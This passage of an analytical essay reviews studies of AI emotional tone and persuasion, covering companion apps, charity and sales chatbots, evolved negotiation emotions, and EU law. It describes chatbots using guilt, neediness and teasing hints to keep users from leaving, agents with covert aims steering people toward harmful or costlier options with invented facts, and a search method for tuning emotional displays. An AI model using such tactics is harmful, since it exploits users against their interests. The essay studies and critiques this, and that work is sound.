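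Experiments can imitate adaptation fairly easily. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people make decisions after no conversation, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one also instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Comparing the two chatbots measures the effect of the instruction but doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident will probably also choose different arguments.

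### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

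Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, neediness, teasing hints or similar tactics, with rates ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, so an app can respond to a goodbye without these tactics. But the audit doesn't establish that the other five companies planned them. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and a language model playing a devoted partner may write clingy goodbyes without being told to.

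To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("Goodbye and take care") | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
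| Hint ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint (grabs the user by the arm) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's abstract reports up to 14 times more engagement. Only the message counts come close to that figure, and the neutral group averaged less than a quarter of a message. The largest effect on time was a sixfold increase, or about 82 seconds.

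Some of this extra engagement came from people trying again to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after one of the five tactics, and participants restated their wish to leave in 75% of them. Many were polite, and one offered to reconnect after eight that evening.

Of the five tactics, the hint had the largest effect and the openly needy reply the smallest, even though the hint expresses the least emotion. It mentions information without revealing it, so users have to send another message to learn more. Its effect therefore seems to come more from the message's content than from its mood.

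De Freitas and colleagues conclude that curiosity and anger, not enjoyment or guilt, kept people talking. In their mediation analysis, curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger was linked to more messages and words after every tactic, but not to more time, which suggests that angry people stayed just long enough to object. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the conclusion about enjoyment. Those who received the hint reported more curiosity than those who received a neutral reply (about 68 against 51 out of 100), but the same enjoyment (57 in both groups).

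The evidence that curiosity made people stay is weaker. In the second experiment, curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 extra seconds, while the total effect in the first was about 82 seconds. Participants also rated their feelings after the conversation ended, so those who stayed may have inferred that they had been curious. Politeness, or a reluctance to leave a message unanswered, could explain much of the rest of the effect.

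The hint worked as well after 5 minutes of talking to the companion as after 15, so it needs very little acquaintance. These short conversations don't show how it would affect someone who has confided in a companion for a year, when guilt might have more force.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 with a neutral reply. Neediness raised it to 70 and restraint raised it to 74, but the hint, which had kept people longest, left it about the same, at 43.

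### Optimistic and pessimistic charity chatbots

Fundraising provides a more direct test of mood. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots about donating to charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational in their arguments, in every combination. The researchers predicted that the optimistic chatbots would raise more money.

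Overall, the chatbot's personality did not affect people's donation decisions. However, those who talked to a pessimistic chatbot tended to donate more, even though they felt worse, felt less attached to the cause, and rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and less competent.

This may be another case of opposing effects, as in the negotiation experiment by Xiao and colleagues. People who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to donate, so if trust caused the donations, a gloomy chatbot should raise less money. But gloom may also make a problem seem more urgent, or lead people to give in order to feel better. A pessimistic chatbot may describe the problem as more serious, which is a difference in content. With about 180 people per attitude, the donation experiment had 80% power only for effects of roughly d = 0.3 or more.

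### What a month of conversation changes

Single sessions can't show what happens when people keep coming back. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whether emotional support from an AI changes where people want to turn next time. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them at random to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

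After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The choices people made beforehand suggest an explanation for this gap other than AI support being habit-forming.

| Assigned partner | Preferred AI beforehand | Preferred AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
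| Person | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap came from people who became less keen on AI after talking to a person. Talking to the AI barely changed the overall preference for AI, although some people who had initially wanted a human came to prefer the AI.

The longer study is better evidence of a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open group, and fell by 1.2 in the impersonal group. Because everyone used the same chatbot, familiarity alone can't explain the difference. Attrition might explain some of it, since the analysis kept fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

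None of these studies isolates the effect of mood. The short experiments compared an AI with a stranger, and the AI also wrote nearly four times as many words per message. In the long study, people were more likely to prefer AI afterwards if it had often expressed empathy or affection, but people who brought it their problems gave it more occasion to do so. The outcome was also a stated preference, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe whom people actually turned to.

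The same trial did vary how expressive the chatbot was. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), some participants typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to an engaging one. Users of both voices ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. The coefficient for dependence was −0.11 with the engaging voice and −0.07 with the neutral one, so there is no sign that the more expressive voice increased dependence.

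People who used the chatbot for longer each day generally had worse outcomes in all three groups. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

### When a chatbot has something to sell

An assistant with a hidden aim can greatly change people's decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people considered imaginary problems, either financial (such as which product to buy) or emotional (such as how to handle a conflict). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first tried to help, the second secretly promoted a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim as the second, plus a list of established psychological tactics.

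| Agent | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral agent and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the one with a hidden aim. The gap is large either way.)

The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to mood, because the agents recommended different things. The third agent also combined charm (flattering or pleasant talk) and guilt with urgency and invented facts. Adding these tactics made no detectable difference to the switches. That might mean emotional pressure adds little once an assistant is giving bad advice, or that an agent with something to promote uses charm without being told to.

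A much larger experiment at the University of Bayreuth used real money and a choice with a provably right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods and asked how much to invest. Participants then chose between two funds that followed the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

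For someone investing all 100 units, fund A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units per payment before returns, and fund B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2. Market returns multiply both figures equally, so fund B is better whatever the market does. For anyone investing 66 units or less, fund A is better. One fund is therefore strictly worse for each person, but few people would notice this at a glance.

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. When a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose it. When the chatbot promoted the worse one, only 34.4% chose the better fund, 29.3 percentage points fewer than without advice. Telling people that the chatbot came from their bank, and that the bank might profit from their choice, made no significant difference. Human advisers with a commission were less effective. When they promoted the worse fund, 48.8% still chose the better one.

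Choosing the wrong fund cost people little, so they had little reason to check the arithmetic. At average returns, someone investing everything would lose about 6 pence out of roughly £2.50 by doing so.

Greubel and colleagues used software to score how positive each adviser's language was, from 0 to 100. Each extra point was associated with a 0.2-percentage-point higher chance that the person followed the advice, or about 10 percentage points for a 50-point difference. This is only a correlation, because the study did not vary the chatbot's mood, and advisers who found their case easy to make may have sounded more cheerful. Positivity also can't explain why the AI did better than the human advisers, who were more positive on average.

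A fall of 29 percentage points is about three times the effect of cooperative faces in de Melo and Terada's prisoner's dilemma, and about twice as large on a standardised scale (roughly 0.6 against 0.3). The comparison is loose because the chatbot gave reasons that bore directly on a confusing choice, while the faces gave hints about an opponent whom participants believed to be human. Still, it shows how easily advice can outweigh mood. Going by the Bayreuth figures, if a cheerful assistant recommended the worse fund to 10% more customers than a neutral one did, the share of customers who choose well would fall by about 5 percentage points, even if the cheerfulness itself affected no one.

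### Tuning an emotional strategy against other machines

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the moods by guessing what might work. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a computer search for effective ones. Their AI buyer follows a policy that specifies a sequence of emotional states, the chance of moving from each state to another, and how random the buyer's behaviour is. The seven states are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral.

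The search works like selective breeding. It starts with a set of random policies and has each one bargain with an AI seller. A policy scores zero if there is no deal. Otherwise, its score is the percentage saved divided by the number of rounds, so saving 40% in eight rounds scores 5, while saving 30% in five rounds scores 6. The program keeps the best policies, combines parts of them, makes random changes and repeats the process.

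Buyers saved 11.4% on average after one round of this process and 41.7% after five. Across all nine pairings of three language models, buyers using the evolved policies saved more than buyers with no assigned emotion or a fixed one. Buyers with a fixed negative emotion often saved more than buyers with none, but their negotiations failed more often.

The size of the savings depends heavily on the set-up. In the example prompts, the seller is not allowed to raise its price, so bargaining can only help the buyer. The paper describes only 20 bargaining scenarios, and the policies may be partly fitted to those. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their policies with random sequences of emotions. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the learned order matters or whether the buyer gains simply from changing emotions.

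The best emotion for an agent also depends on what the agent's owner wants. In *Deal Me Maybe*, where researchers set each agent's emotion by prompt, fearful AI buyers got an average discount of 17.4% when they reached a deal, compared with 10.1% for happy buyers. But happy buyers reached a deal about eight times as often. Multiplying the discount by the deal rate gives an average saving per attempt of 2.9% for happy buyers and 0.6% for fearful ones. An owner who can try many sellers might still prefer a fearful agent for the larger discount.

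In both studies, both parties were AI systems. The results show that a developer can tune an emotional display to work on a language model, but not that a person would yield to it. A person might take offence, recognise the pattern or walk away. The method does carry over to people, because the search needs a score and many conversations but no theory of emotion. A company could run the same search with customers in place of the AI sellers and revenue in place of savings. The program would then keep any display that raised revenue, including one that worked by making people anxious.

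### Influence, manipulation and harm

An assistant can change someone's mind without manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject.

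An expressed mood can be persuasion or manipulation. A seller's system that shows irritation only when an offer is close to its real limit gives the buyer accurate information, but one that shows irritation at every offer to make buyers think the limit is near misleads them. A companion's claim that it needs the user is hard to defend as information. A steadily cheerful voice may just be a manner that people like, and neither persuade nor manipulate them.

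Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm to a person's decision process, which manipulation causes even when the attempt fails, from harm to the outcome, which requires that the person changes course and ends up worse off. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, using decisions about public policy, finance and health. In one condition they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another they gave it a covert goal without telling it to use those techniques, and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

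The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds, so counting guilt trips in a chatbot's transcripts is a poor substitute for measuring what its users do. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of success also counts people whom the model persuaded with good reasons.

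To show harm, an experiment needs more than a difference between groups. If customers of a cheerful assistant spend more, they may be buying things they are glad to have. Researchers have to show that people chose worse by their own standards, and three of the studies above suggest ways to do it:

- People can state what they want before the display. Someone who has said goodbye and repeats it a minute later has been kept against a stated wish, at least briefly.
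- Researchers can offer options that everyone would rank in the same order, whatever their taste for risk, like the two funds in Bayreuth.
- People can reconsider once they know what happened, and researchers can count how many change their minds.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used the third method with shopping chatbots that promoted sponsored books. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants change their decision.

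The same method would work for mood. Suppose 30 of 100 customers buy a product from a neutral assistant and 40 of 100 buy it from a cheerful one. Both groups then learn how the company chose the assistant's tone and can return the product for a full refund. If 2 customers in the neutral group and 9 in the cheerful group return it, 7 of the 10 extra sales were to people who didn't want the product on reflection. If 2 return it in each group, the cheerful assistant sold more without obvious harm. Both groups need the same explanation, because learning about a sales tactic can annoy people into returning something they like.

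### What the law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they impair people's ability to decide and also cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission issued guidelines on the banned practices in July 2025.

The ban requires significant harm, which makes it difficult to apply to an expressed mood. A companion that delays someone by 82 seconds, or a chatbot that costs someone 6 pence, would be unlikely to meet that requirement on that evidence alone. The same display might meet it if it were repeated every day or affected a decision about a pension. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure smaller harms, partly because small harms to many people can add up, and partly because experimenters can't ethically cause serious ones. That ethical limit leaves a gap between the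 harm an experiment can demonstrate and the harm the ban requires.

Article 50 of the Act, which a 2026 regulation amended, has a lower threshold. Since 2 August 2026, providers have generally had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Greubel and colleagues point out that this doesn't tell people whose interests the AI serves, and their results suggest that disclosing those interests may not help much. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues found that 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored product after the researchers had warned them about promotion and labelled the products, although only one in five of the products on display was sponsored.

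Rules for particular industries can cover more than rules about AI. Under EU investment law, a chatbot that uses a customer's circumstances to recommend a particular fund is generally giving investment advice, so the firm must act in the customer's best interests and manage its conflicts of interest. In the United States, brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers have a similar duty, which they can't satisfy through disclosure alone. These rules apply whether the adviser is a person or a program, and whatever its tone. They don't require proof that a cheerful tone caused the sale, only that the recommendation was bad for that customer. No comparable standard exists for judging whether a companion app should have let a user end a conversation.
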